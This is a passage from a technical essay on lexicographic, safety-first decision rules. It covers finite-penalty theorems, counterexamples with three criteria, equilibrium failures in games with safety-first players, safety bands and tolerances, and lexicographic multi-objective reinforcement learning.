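Operations researchers, who study methods for planning and allocation, have a longer history with this question. They call a strict order of objectives preemptive and a weighted sum nonpreemptive. Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that finite weights are always enough when the objectives are linear and the attainable set is a bounded polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. For r objectives in order of priority, some finite M makes the weights

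1, 1/M, 1/M², …, 1/M^(r−1)

give the same solutions as the strict order.

The theorem holds because a linear score on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. There are finitely many corners to compare, and each comparison comes out right once M is large enough, so any M above the largest of these thresholds works for all of them. The mixtures of A, B, C and D form a polytope when we describe them by s and s·u, so a single penalty could select C. The disc has no flat sides, so the theorem does not apply to it.

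The theorem guarantees that M exists but does not show how to find it. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (1982) covers how to characterise and compute such weights. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Linear Programming using Grossone Methodology* (Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, 2018) points out that finding M can take longer than optimising the objectives one at a time. It instead uses infinitesimal weights, which need no search but require an algorithm that can calculate with infinitesimals.

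A formula for M is more useful if it covers many problems at once. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, give one for linear problems with constraints of the form Ax ≥ b, where A is a matrix of whole numbers and b lists the limits, such as budgets or levels of demand. Earlier formulas depended on b. Theirs is

N ≥ 3·Δ(A)·max‖c_j‖₁.

N corresponds to M. Δ(A) is the largest absolute value of the determinant of any square submatrix of A, and ‖c_j‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the integer coefficients in objective j.

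For example, suppose a plant must meet a demand of b from a risky process and a safe one. One unit of the risky process meets as much demand as 1,000 units of the safe process. The plant minimises its use of the risky process first and the safe one second. Any weight above 1,000 on the risky process gives the right plan whatever the demand, because each risky unit then counts for more than the 1,000 safe units that could replace it. The formula gives a sufficient weight of 3,000.

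Sugishita and Carvalho's result gives one N that works for every limit b, instead of an N that depends on b. The result holds A and the objectives fixed. If the risky process could be any number of times more productive, no single N would work.

### Weights that expire

An automated vehicle's planner may have to obey safety rules first, legal rules second and comfort rules third, and use performance only to break ties. It makes a new plan many times a second. Following the strict order takes a separate optimisation for each level each time, while a weighted sum takes only one.

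Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, determine which weights give the right answer when the problem is convex, meaning that the set of plans contains every average of its members and the costs curve upwards or are straight. Finite weights work exactly when the flat surface of plans with equal weighted scores touches the attainable set at the lexicographic best without cutting into it. Many surfaces can do this at a corner, but at the rightmost point of the disc only a vertical line can, and it gives performance no weight.

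Whether a finite weight can prevent violations also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose that breaking a rule by an amount v improves performance by 3v. A linear penalty of w·v prevents any violation once w exceeds 3. With a squared penalty, w·v², the best choice is v = 3/(2w), so some violation remains at every finite w. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove more generally that no finite weight on a squared penalty eliminates the violation when the marginal loss in performance from obeying the rule is positive in the limit, and that the violation shrinks in proportion to 1/w.

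They also tested the common practice of spacing the weights far apart, in the ratio 100:10:1. Weights calibrated on driving records were nearly equal across the three levels in nine of eleven types of scenario. Where the records constrained the weight on comfort, it had to be at least about 89, but the usual practice set it at 10. A large ratio between the levels did not help if the lowest level had too little weight relative to performance.

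No single set of weights stayed valid at all the sampled moments of a driving episode. Typically, weights valid at one moment had failed by the next sample. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the weighted sum and returning to the strict order when it fails, though their monitor caught only some of the failures. These results come from simulations with one set of 25 rules, but they show that having valid weights for each situation does not guarantee a single set that works for all of them, even within one episode.

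### Three criteria

With two criteria and a compact set, any sequence of penalties that grows without limit leads to the lexicographic best. With three, this can fail. Consider the point (0, 0, 0) together with all the points

(−t², t, −1/8), for t from 0 to 1.

The set is compact. Only two of its points have a first entry of 0, the highest possible: the separate point (0, 0, 0) and the end of the curve, (0, 0, −1/8). They tie on the second entry, and (0, 0, 0) ranks higher because its third entry is larger.

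Now give the three criteria the weights M², M and 1, which are Sherali and Soyster's weights multiplied by M². The point (0, 0, 0) scores 0. A point on the curve scores

−M²t² + Mt − 1/8.

This is highest at t = 1/(2M), where it equals −1/4 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8. For every M of at least 1/2, the maximiser is therefore on the curve, at

(−1/(4M²), 1/(2M), −1/8).

As M grows, this converges to (0, 0, −1/8). The first two entries approach the right values, but the third stays at −1/8.

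The earlier proof fails because of the middle criterion. The maximiser loses 1/(4M²) on the first criterion, or 1/4 after weighting, and gains 1/(2M) on the second, or 1/2 after weighting. Both changes shrink to zero as M grows, but their weighted values stay the same, so the net gain of 1/4 always exceeds the loss of 1/8 on the third criterion.

Randomising does not remove the problem. If mixing options averages each criterion, a mixture's score is the average of its options' scores and cannot beat the best point on the curve. The lexicographic best is still (0, 0, 0), because a mixture with a first entry of 0 can use only (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1/8). The failure therefore also occurs on a compact convex set.

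If t could take only finitely many values, the mixtures would form a polytope and Sherali and Soyster's theorem would apply. If the smallest positive t is 0.001, any M above about 854 selects (0, 0, 0). The required M grows without limit as the smallest positive t approaches zero.

#### Faster-growing weights

Giving the first criterion more weight fixes this example. With weights w₁, w₂ and 1, the best score on the curve is w₂²/(4w₁) − 1/8, provided w₁ is at least w₂/2. This is negative when w₁ > 2w₂². The weights M³, M and 1 satisfy this for every M above 2, and the best choice is then exactly (0, 0, 0). Even 3M², M and 1 would work.

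But the weights M³, M and 1 fail if we replace −t² with −t³. At t = 1/(2M), the curve then scores −1/8 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/4, which is again more than 0. Any other schedule of weights that is fixed in advance, with w₂ growing without limit, also fails on some set. For each stage, the set includes a point with a second entry of 1/w₂, a third entry of −1/8 and a negative first entry so close to 0 that it lowers the score by at most 1/2. That point scores at least 1 − 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, so it beats (0, 0, 0).

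No single schedule works for every compact set, but we can construct one for any given set. By the two-criteria result, we can fix w₂ and raise w₁ until the maximisers are as close as we like to the options that are best on the first criterion and, among those, have the highest weighted sum of the other two. We then raise w₂ and repeat, increasing w₁ much further each time.

### Exponential losses

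A related literature studies a lexicographic comparison in which the criteria have no fixed order. This method sorts each option's entries from lowest to highest, then compares the lowest entries, then the second lowest, and so on. It suits entries on a common scale, such as the bandwidth a network gives each user. *Lexicographic Optimization* (Abernethy, Schapire and Syed, 2024) contrasts it with the fixed order that Sherali and Soyster used.

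Sorting safety and payoff from lowest to highest would be a poor way to compare them, because the order depends on the payoff's units. Strategy A has s = 0.999 and u = 5, so safety would come first. If the analyst restated the payoff in thousands, it would become 0.005 and come before safety. The results about sorting are still relevant because they concern another single score that approaches a lexicographic order.

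The score is the exponential loss, the sum of exp(−c·xᵢ) over the entries xᵢ of an option, and lower is better. As c grows, the term for the lowest entry dominates the sum. Abernethy and colleagues ask whether the options that minimise the loss converge to the lexicographically best option.

The lexicographic best can be found step by step, by maximising the lowest entry, then the second lowest without reducing the lowest, and so on. A set is called stable if small errors in these steps lead only to small errors in the final result. On a stable set, the minimisers converge to the lexicographic best as the penalty grows, even if the minimisation is very slightly inexact. All convex polytopes are stable.

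Other compact convex sets need not be. In one of their examples, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, x₂ and x₃ lie between 0 and 1, and

x₁(x₃ − 1) ≥ x₂².

The lexicographic optimum is (0, 0, 1). A procedure that allows an error of ε at each step can end at (−ε², ε/2, 3/4), so the third entry falls short by 1/4 however small ε is. As with the curve, a tiny loss on the first entry allows a much larger gain on the second.

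Abernethy and colleagues prove that the exponential loss can fail in eight or more dimensions. Their example is a set made of two line segments that share an endpoint. For every c of at least 2, the highest entry of the minimiser is at least 1/2 too low. In 2021, Diana and colleagues found an unstable set for each size of error, whereas this single set is unstable at every size.

Those two segments do not form a convex set, but the loss also fails on the convex example. At c = 100, the lexicographic best has a loss of about 2, while (−0.001, 0.03, 0.1) has a loss of about 1.155. For large c, the lowest loss available at a given x₃ is roughly

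1 + (log c)²/(c(1 − x₃)),

as long as x₃ is not too close to 0. Lower values of x₃ therefore reduce the loss, and the minimisers converge to (0, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 1).

Abernethy and colleagues show that, on any set with a lexicographic best, each of the two lowest entries falls short of its best value by at most (log n)/c, where n is the number of entries. With three entries and c = 100, this bound is about 0.011.

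The remaining entries can take arbitrarily long to converge, even on a stable set such as a line segment. Abernethy and colleagues use the segment from (ε, ε, 1) to (0, 2/3, 2/3), with ε small and positive. The first endpoint is the lexicographic best, but only because its lowest entry is higher by ε. If ε is 10⁻³⁰, the minimiser at c = 100 is the other endpoint, whose highest entry is 2/3 instead of 1. At c = 1,000, the minimiser's highest entry is about 0.966. On any one segment the shortfall eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/c, but a smaller ε can delay this beyond any c chosen in advance.

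## Equilibrium when players put safety first

When a single decision-maker chooses from a compact set, growing penalties lead to the lexicographically best strategy. But in a game, the safety and payoff of each player's strategy also depend on what the others do. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs.

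In matching pennies, Row chooses U or D while Column chooses L or R. Row wins if the result is (U, L) or (D, R), and Column wins otherwise. Whatever the result, the loser would have won by choosing differently, so there is no equilibrium in unmixed strategies. But if both players toss fair coins, each wins half the time and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many unmixed strategies has an equilibrium, provided that the players can randomise and that they maximise expected payoff.

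### Why the proof needs continuity

A common proof that an equilibrium exists uses best replies, which are the strategies a player likes best given what the others are doing. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if best replies meet two conditions. First, every mixture of a player's best replies must also be a best reply. Second, if the opponents' strategies approach a limit and the player's best replies to them approach a strategy X, then X must be a best reply to that limit.

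When payoffs are continuous, if every strategy in a convergent sequence does at least as well as any alternative, so does the strategy at the limit. This can fail when players are lexicographic, comparing payoffs only between equally safe strategies. A strategy may be strictly safer than its rival all along the sequence but only equally safe in the limit, where its lower payoff makes it the worse choice.

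When players put safety first, a game may have no equilibrium, even if they can randomise. In Turrini's example, each player maximises the probability of reaching a goal and uses expected payoff only to break ties. The game is matching pennies with winning as the goal, except that Row also receives a payoff of 1 for losing at (D, L).

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | Row wins | Column wins |
| D | Column wins, Row is paid 1 | Row wins |

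If Column plays L more than half the time, Row's best reply is U, and Column should then switch to R. If Column plays L less than half the time, Row's best reply is D, and Column should then switch to L. If Column plays L exactly half the time, U and D are equally likely to win, but D also has an expected payoff of 1/2, so Row plays D for certain and Column should again switch to L.

Suppose instead that winning is worth a finite amount M, greater than 1, which Row adds to any other payoff. Row is then indifferent between U and D when Column plays L with probability

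M/(2M − 1).

At that point Row is willing to toss a fair coin, which makes Column indifferent too, so the game has an equilibrium. Column plays L with probability 0.526 at M = 10 and about 0.50025 at M = 1000. As M grows, the equilibria approach both players tossing fair coins, but that limit is not an equilibrium for the lexicographic players, because Row would switch to D.

Turrini regards these preferences as very natural but mostly works with finite bonuses for reaching a goal, so that Nash's theorem still applies. An equilibrium can exist even without continuity. If the consolation payoff is removed, each player tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium for lexicographic players as well. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2025) studies bidders with discontinuous real-valued payoffs and proves that a mixed equilibrium exists for any number of bidders, although there is none in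 pure strategies.

### Zero-sum games

Fishburn (1971), in *On the foundations of game theory*, showed that non-Archimedean utilities can be unsatisfactory even for finite two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This contradicted R. M. Thrall's conclusion, in the 1954 book that also contains Hausner's theorem on lexicographic utilities, that "non-Archimedean utilities are perfectly satisfactory for game theory".

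With ordinary payoffs, the most Row can guarantee in such a game equals the least Column can hold Row to. Strategies that achieve these bounds are called minimax strategies, and together they form an equilibrium. Fishburn found that with non-Archimedean utilities, one or both players may have no minimax strategy, and there may be no equilibrium even when both have one.

A zero-sum version of Turrini's game shows how minimax strategies can fail to form an equilibrium. Suppose Column wants first to minimize Row's chance of winning and then, if that is tied, to minimize Row's payoff. Row can guarantee a winning probability of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, but this cannot guarantee a positive payoff, because Column can reply with R. Column can hold Row to a winning probability of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, but Row can reply with D and get an expected payoff of 1/2. Neither player has a strategy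 with a better guarantee. The two guarantees match on the chance of winning but not on the payoff, and the game has no equilibrium.

In another zero-sum game, Row has no minimax strategy. The first number in each cell is 1 if Row reaches the goal, and the second is Row's payoff.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

If Row plays U with a small probability ε, Column has to play L, since R would give Row a chance of reaching the goal. Row's expected payoff is then 1 − ε, so Row wants ε to be as small as possible. But if ε is zero, Column can safely play R, and Row's payoff falls to 0. Row can therefore guarantee any expected payoff below 1 but not 1 itself, so no strategy gives the best guarantee.

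Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) use "lexicographic Nash equilibrium" in a different sense, to characterise stricter versions of Nash equilibrium. Their players have lexicographic beliefs rather than ranked goals, and consult their secondary beliefs about what opponents will do only when their primary ones leave two strategies tied.

### Limits of equilibria under growing penalties

The game with a finite penalty M has an equilibrium whenever Nash's theorem applies, so one might look for a lexicographic equilibrium by letting M grow. According to Kirk's Theorem 3, any accumulation point of the penalised games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the lexicographic game. An accumulation point is a combination of strategies that the equilibria approach along some sequence of growing penalties.

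The theorem fails even with one player, for whom an equilibrium is just a best strategy, because Kirk's ranking and weighted loss can order strategies differently by safety. The ranking places a strategy with survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and so on above one with a steady 0.89, but the first has a loss of 0.30 and the second 0.11. Even if the steady strategy's expected payoff is 5 lower, it scores higher once M exceeds about 26. It is therefore the best choice at every large M and in the limit, but the lexicographic ranking places the other strategy first.

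Measuring safety by the single number s would remove this disagreement, but with two players the theorem would still be false.

In this example game, Row chooses 1, 2 or 3 and Column chooses a, b or c at the same time. Three of the nine cells mean permanent failure for both players. The other six are completely safe and list Row's payoff followed by Column's.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | failure |
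| 2 | failure | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | failure | 1, 0 |

Any failure happens immediately, so the probability of survival, s, is the same at every horizon and Kirk's weighted loss is 1 − s. Both players maximise s and use payoffs to break ties. We can show that there is no equilibrium by checking every set of columns that Column might use.

- One column: against a, rows 1 and 3 are safe and row 1 pays more, so Row plays 1. Column would then earn more by switching to b, which is just as safe. Against b, Row plays 2 and Column would switch to c. Against c, Row plays 3 and Column would switch to a.
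- Two columns: only one row is safe against both. It is row 1 against a and b, row 2 against b and c, and row 3 against a and c. Row plays that row for certain, and Column then has a single best column, so Column would not mix.
- Three columns: Column will mix all three only if they are equally safe. Column a fails against row 2, b against row 3 and c against row 1, so Row has to play each row with probability 1/3. Row will do that only if the rows are equally safe, which requires Column to play each column with probability 1/3. But row 1 then has an expected payoff of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the other rows, so Row plays 1 for certain.

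The lexicographic game therefore has no equilibrium. If the payoff for row 1 against column a were 1 instead of 2, the equal mixtures would be an equilibrium, but any other positive payoff in that cell rules them out.

Now suppose that failure costs each player a finite M. For every positive M, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Row plays each row with probability 1/3, and Column plays a, b and c with probabilities

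(M² + M + 1)/N, (M² + M + 2)/N and (M² + 2M + 2)/N, where N = 3M² + 4M + 5.

| M | a | b | c | Extra risk of row 1 over row 2 | Extra payoff of row 1 over row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3217 | 0.3246 | 0.3536 | 0.0319 | 0.319 |
| 100 | 0.3322 | 0.3322 | 0.3355 | 0.0033 | 0.332 |
| 1,000 | 0.3332 | 0.3332 | 0.3336 | 0.0003 | 0.333 |

Column plays c slightly more often than the other columns, which makes row 1 slightly riskier than row 2. Multiplied by M, this extra risk exactly cancels row 1's extra payoff, so Row is willing to mix. As M grows, the extra risk shrinks to zero while the extra payoff approaches 1/3. In the limit the two rows are equally risky, so Row would switch to row 1 for its higher payoff. The equilibria therefore converge to a combination that is not a lexicographic equilibrium.

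Raising the penalty does not make this game safer either. Row always plays each row with probability 1/3, so the game fails a third of the time at every M, even though six of the nine cells are safe. A single decision-maker controlling both choices could pick one of those six. With two players, one of them can always gain by switching from a safe cell to another safe cell, so both randomize and sometimes land in an unsafe one.

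#### What remains of the theorem

If safety is measured by s, the limit does have one of the properties Kirk claims. In an equilibrium at penalty M, no player can raise the probability of survival by more than R/M by changing strategy alone, where R is the range of payoffs. This is the same bound as for a single decision-maker. In the limit, no player can improve safety at all by changing strategy alone, though a player may still be able to gain payoff without losing safety.

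The theorem also holds when the equilibria stop changing as M grows. In a finite game, a combination of strategies is a lexicographic equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium at every large enough M. Each player has only finitely many unmixed strategies to switch to, and mixing them does no better than the best of them, so some finite M is large enough for every comparison. In the three-by-three game, Column's mixture keeps changing with M, so the game has no lexicographic equilibrium.

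*Pair-valued bi-matrix games and lexicographic equilibrium strategy profiles* gives a test for two-player games that needs no penalties. A pair of strategies passes if it is an equilibrium on the first criterion alone and neither player has an action that ties with their strategy on that criterion and does better on the second. The equal mixtures are an equilibrium on safety, but they fail the test because row 1 ties on safety and has a higher payoff.

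### Whose failure comes first

Turrini's players have opposing goals, whereas Kirk's all put the survival of the same game first. This matters in Kirk's own model of a bank run. Suppose that the bank's reserves are so low that one more withdrawal will exhaust them. A depositor can withdraw 10 now or wait one period at a cost of 1. If the depositor waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that the bank fails anyway and pays only 4. Waiting is worth

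0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8,

so a depositor who maximises expected payoff withdraws.

Kirk uses this kind of comparison to prove that impatient depositors will bring down the bank, and describes their withdrawals as rational under the lexicographic ranking. But that ranking puts the bank's survival first. Withdrawing makes failure certain, while waiting leaves an 80 per cent chance of survival, so a depositor who follows the ranking waits, whatever the payoffs. Withdrawing makes sense for someone who puts their own savings first.

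A bank may fail even if every depositor puts its survival first. If there are two or more depositors and all of them are about to withdraw, none can save the bank by waiting alone. Withdrawing is then no worse for the bank's survival than waiting, and because the bank fails either way, there are no payoffs conditional on survival to break the tie. Under Kirk's definitions, everyone withdrawing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone waiting. Kirk calls equilibria that cause avoidable failure inadmissible, but excluding the run requires a further condition, such as allowing depositors to change their plans together.

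### Games in which players take turns

Some games with lexicographic players are sure to have an equilibrium. Turrini shows that these players can still simplify a game by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. If only one combination of strategies remains, it is the game's unique equilibrium.

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) proves a broader result for turn-based zero-sum games. The game has finitely many states, each controlled by one of the two players, Max or Min, and chance can affect the result of every move. Max has a ranked list of objectives, each of which is to reach or forever avoid certain states. Max tries to maximize the list of success probabilities in lexicographic order, and Min tries to minimize it.

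In every such game, the best list Max can guarantee is also the lowest Min can hold Max to. Both players have strategies that achieve this list without randomising, and these strategies form an equilibrium. In matching pennies, a player randomises to stay unpredictable, but unpredictability has no value when players take turns and see each other's moves. Players therefore never need to keep an opponent exactly indifferent, which Turrini's players could not do.

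The strict order of objectives also helps, because if Max instead has to meet separate probability targets for several objectives at once, the outcome can depend on which player must commit to a strategy first.

Chatterjee and colleagues find optimal strategies by taking the objectives in order. They solve the game for the most important objective, delete the moves that are not optimal for it, and solve what is left for the next one. Deleting moves is not enough when reaching a target ranks above avoiding danger. In one of their examples, Max can circle between two states without ever losing the chance to reach the target later. Circling forever reaches the target with probability 0 and avoids danger with probability 1, whereas the optimal strategy achieves 1/2 and 1/4. The algorithm therefore requires Max to keep trying until the target is reached or can no longer be reached. When avoiding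 danger comes first, keeping only the safest moves is enough, as it was for a single decision-maker.

The second objective can also represent a payoff. If the game ends with a payoff of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, we can replace the payoff with a 0.7 chance of reaching a target. Maximising the probability of reaching the target is then the same as maximising the expected payoff.

If the game stops as soon as it reaches any of the states named in the objectives, an optimal strategy can depend on the current state alone. Otherwise, a player may have to remember which of those states the game has already visited. Suppose that Max most wants to visit q and next most wants to visit r. From the starting state p, Max can move to either, but only r leads back to p, and Min can keep the game at q forever. Max should therefore visit r first, even though it matters less, then return to p and go to q.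 This requires a different move on each visit to p.

In *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives*, Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2023) state that with n objectives a strategy may have to distinguish as many as 2ⁿ − 1 situations, but never more, which means 3 for two objectives and 1,023 for ten. One of their test cases is an autonomous car that first minimises the probability of an accident and then maximises the probability of reaching its destination. For objectives about what happens infinitely often, such as repeatedly returning to a charging station, they prove that a single decision-maker facing chance has an optimal strategy, but they leave the two-player case open.

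### More than two players

Le Roux and Pauly study games without chance in which any number of players take turns. Each player cares first about the long-run average payoff and then about reaching a target, an ordering that no payoff function can express. They show that every such game on a finite graph has an equilibrium in which each player needs only finite memory.

The equilibrium relies on threats. Each player follows a plan that is the best available against hostile opponents. If one player deviates, all the others join forces to ensure that player gains nothing by it. The others must be able to carry out this punishment with limited memory. In the game between one player and everyone else, the player with the threshold to beat needs at most one bit of memory, and the opposing side needs none.

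Putting a recurring duty ahead of the average payoff can rule out equilibria with finite memory. In one of Le Roux and Pauly's examples, a single player gets nothing unless the game visits a certain state infinitely often, but must give up some payoff at each visit. The player can bring the average as close to 1 as desired by making the visits rarer. Any finite-memory strategy can therefore be improved slightly, so none is best. A player with unlimited memory could leave longer and longer gaps between visits and get an average of exactly 1. Finite memory is enough if we accept a strategy when no change would raise its payoff by more than some small ε, and Le Roux and Pauly extend this to any number of players.

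When players move simultaneously, we may have to look for equilibria game by game. *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* considers games in which each player's first priority is to visit certain states infinitely often and second is to keep their average costs low. It shows that an algorithm can decide whether such a game has a strict Nash equilibrium.

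## Weakening the priority: bands, tolerances and constraints

An analyst who needs a single number for each strategy can get one by giving safety less than full priority. Most practical methods do this, either by treating small differences in safety as ties or by setting a minimum level of safety and ranking the strategies that meet it by payoff alone.

### Safety bands

Suppose we divide the safety scale into bands of width d and round each safety level down to the bottom of its band. The band number is then the whole part of s/d. Let

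V = (band number) + σ(u),

where σ is Balogh's function, which rises with u but stays between 0 and 1.

With d = 0.001, A and C fall in band 999, D in band 998 and B in band 990. The scores are about 999.9991 for C, 999.9933 for A, 998.99995 for D and 990.99995 for B, so they rank the strategies in full lexicographic order. No payoff can move a strategy into a higher band, and within a band the strategy that performs better always scores higher.

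The ranking also has payoff-scale invariance, even if the analyst leaves σ unchanged. Replacing u with au + b doesn't move a strategy to another band or change the order of performances within one. The formula V = s + 0.001 × u/(1 + u) lacked this invariance because its payoff term could outweigh small differences in s. Here performance can't outweigh a difference in band number, which is at least 1, so it affects only the order within a band.

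V has finitely many bands, which is within the limit of countably many levels at which performance can matter. But it jumps at every band edge and ignores differences in safety within a band. A strategy with s = 0.998999 is only a millionth less safe than A, but it falls in band 998 and ranks below A even if it pays a trillion. Strategies with safety levels of 0.9990 and 0.9999 share a band, so the first ranks higher if it pays a penny more, although it is ten times as likely to fail. When extra risk brings extra payoff, the agent will tend to choose one of the most dangerous strategies in the best band it can reach, though it always gives up less than d in safety.

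A real-valued evaluation cannot also break ties in performance by safety within a band if safety and performance vary freely there. Ranking the safer of two equally performing strategies higher would make the order inside the band lexicographic, with performance first and safety second, and Debreu's counting argument would apply with the two criteria swapped.

Bands also violate independence. A strategy with s = 0.9991 and u = 10 ranks above one with s = 0.9995 and u = 5, because both are in band 999. Mixing each with a third strategy that has s = 0.9987, by a fair coin toss, gives safety levels of 0.9989 and 0.9991. These fall in different bands, so the order reverses.

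In return, bands reduce the problem that estimates almost never tie. In the tests that simulated A and C 10,000 times each, bands of 0.001 raise the share of ties from about 9 per cent to about half. That share is still low because the true safety level of A and C, 0.999, lies exactly on the edge between two bands. With bands of 0.002, that level is in the middle of a band, and the two estimates fall in the same band more than 99 per cent of the time.

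### Packing ranked rules into one score

Bands can handle a long list of ranked criteria. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use them to plan the movements of an automated vehicle when it cannot obey every rule. They object to exact lexicographic comparison partly because it is too sensitive. If one plan violates the top rule by 3.005 and another by 3.006, exact comparison chooses the first, even if the first violates the next rule by 100 and the second by only 2.

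Their method divides the possible violations of each rule into intervals and numbers the intervals from 0, which means no violation. It then writes the numbers side by side in binary, with the most important rule on the left. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle that blocks its lane. Collision is either 0 or 1 and needs one bit. Lack of progress runs from 0 to 6 and needs three bits, and leaving the lane runs from 0 to 3 and needs two. The score, which the planner minimises, is therefore

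32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane.

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stay in the lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

A collision adds 32, and the worst possible result on the other two rules adds only 27, so those two rules can never outweigh a collision. These weights work for the same reason as a finite penalty above R/g.

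Halder and colleagues' full planner has twelve rules. The two most important are yes-or-no, and the other ten have 31 violation intervals each. Encoding all twelve takes 52 bits, which just fits into the 53 that a standard double-precision number can hold exactly. They compared the single score with the usual method of optimising one rule at a time, using the same sampling algorithm for both, on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The usual method took 4.9 seconds on average and the single score took 0.38. The usual method also found no feasible plan in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, partly because the experiment enforced earlier results by discarding every sampled plan that made them worse. Where it did find a plan, the two methods performed almost equally well.

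The intervals can change which plan ranks best. When two plans fall in the same interval on one rule, the choice between them depends on a less important rule and may go to the plan that an exact comparison would reject. In one test with eight rules and five intervals for each, the chosen plan violated the second rule more than necessary, which let it satisfy the third. Across 10,000 random problems, the average excess violation fell as the number of intervals grew.

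### Tolerances between pairs

The edges of bands are arbitrary, so it is tempting to do without them and ignore any gap of up to 0.01 between the two strategies being compared. Consider three strategies:

| Strategy | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.990 | 1 |
| G | 0.982 | 2 |
| H | 0.974 | 3 |

F and G differ by 0.008 in safety, which is within the tolerance, so G ranks higher for its payoff. H ranks above G for the same reason. But F and H differ by 0.016, which exceeds the tolerance, so F ranks above H. The ranking is a cycle, so no evaluation V can represent it, because V(G) > V(F) and V(H) > V(G) imply V(H) > V(F). Hausner's lists can't represent it either.

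The cycle exposes the agent to a sure loss. If it starts with F, it will swap F for G, and then G for H. It will then swap H for a version of F that pays only 0.9, since payoffs don't count when the gap in safety is too large. It ends up as safe as it began and 0.1 poorer. With bands of 0.01 this can't happen, because F, G and H fall in bands 99, 98 and 97.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. In one of his examples, an employer puts intelligence first but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores are within about 3 points, the employer chooses the more experienced one. The rule sounds sensible for any single pair of candidates, but it produces the same cycle.

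Tversky looked for the pattern in choices among five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00, and each card showed the chance as a sector of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. He screened 18 students and kept eight who showed signs of the pattern. Each then compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but preferred the gamble with the best odds to the one with the largest prize 85 per cent of the time. The violations of transitivity were statistically significant for five of the eight. Another student, who described following almost exactly this rule, did not think it could lead to a cycle but was not sure.

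Researchers disagree about how common such cycles are in people. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the finding remained controversial because Tversky's statistical analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Ranyard and Taylor report in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications agreed with Tversky but later research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that one version of the rule predicts. An agent programmed to follow the rule will have cyclic preferences regardless of how common they are in people.

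An agent can still choose from a cycle by considering all the options at once. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) studies a procedure that applies the criteria in order, each time eliminating every option that falls short of the best remaining one by more than the tolerance. Given F, G and H, it eliminates H because H is 0.016 less safe than F, and then picks G for its payoff. But if F is unavailable, H is within 0.01 of the safest remaining option, and the procedure picks H. The agent's choice changes from G to H when it loses an option it would not have chosen anyway, which never happens to an agent that maximises a fixed evaluation.

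### Tolerances in learning algorithms

Learning algorithms need a tolerance because they work with estimates, which rarely tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for agents with several rewards ranked by priority. In one family of these algorithms, the agent estimates how much of each reward will follow each available action. It keeps the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a tolerance τ of the highest, then does the same for the second reward among the remaining actions, and so on.

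They prove that the agent learns a lexicographically best policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than every gap between the true values of two actions. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, the only case in which the second reward counts. The proof seems to need only that τ be smaller than every nonzero gap. But a designer usually can't know the smallest nonzero gap in advance, which was also the difficulty in choosing a finite penalty.

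For an arbitrary τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual loss on the first reward is at most

τ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 0.1, a hundred times the tolerance, because the agent may give up τ at every step. The same happens with undiscounted safety. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 0.001 risk of failure and a higher payoff. Each risk is within the tolerance, so the agent takes all of them and survives with a probability of only about 0.905. A tolerance on the safety of whole strategies would not allow this.

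A similar bound holds for the second reward, but not for the third. Allowing small losses on the first reward can admit actions that do better on the second but may be arbitrarily bad on the third. Growing penalties also failed at the third criterion. Skalse and colleagues say that shrinking τ gradually to zero should help in practice. But if τ shrinks faster than the estimates improve, the agent may keep treating equally good actions as different.

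Another family of their algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms improve the second reward on the condition that the first stays close to the value already achieved, and they increase the weight on the first while that condition fails. At any moment the agent is optimizing a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change as it learns.

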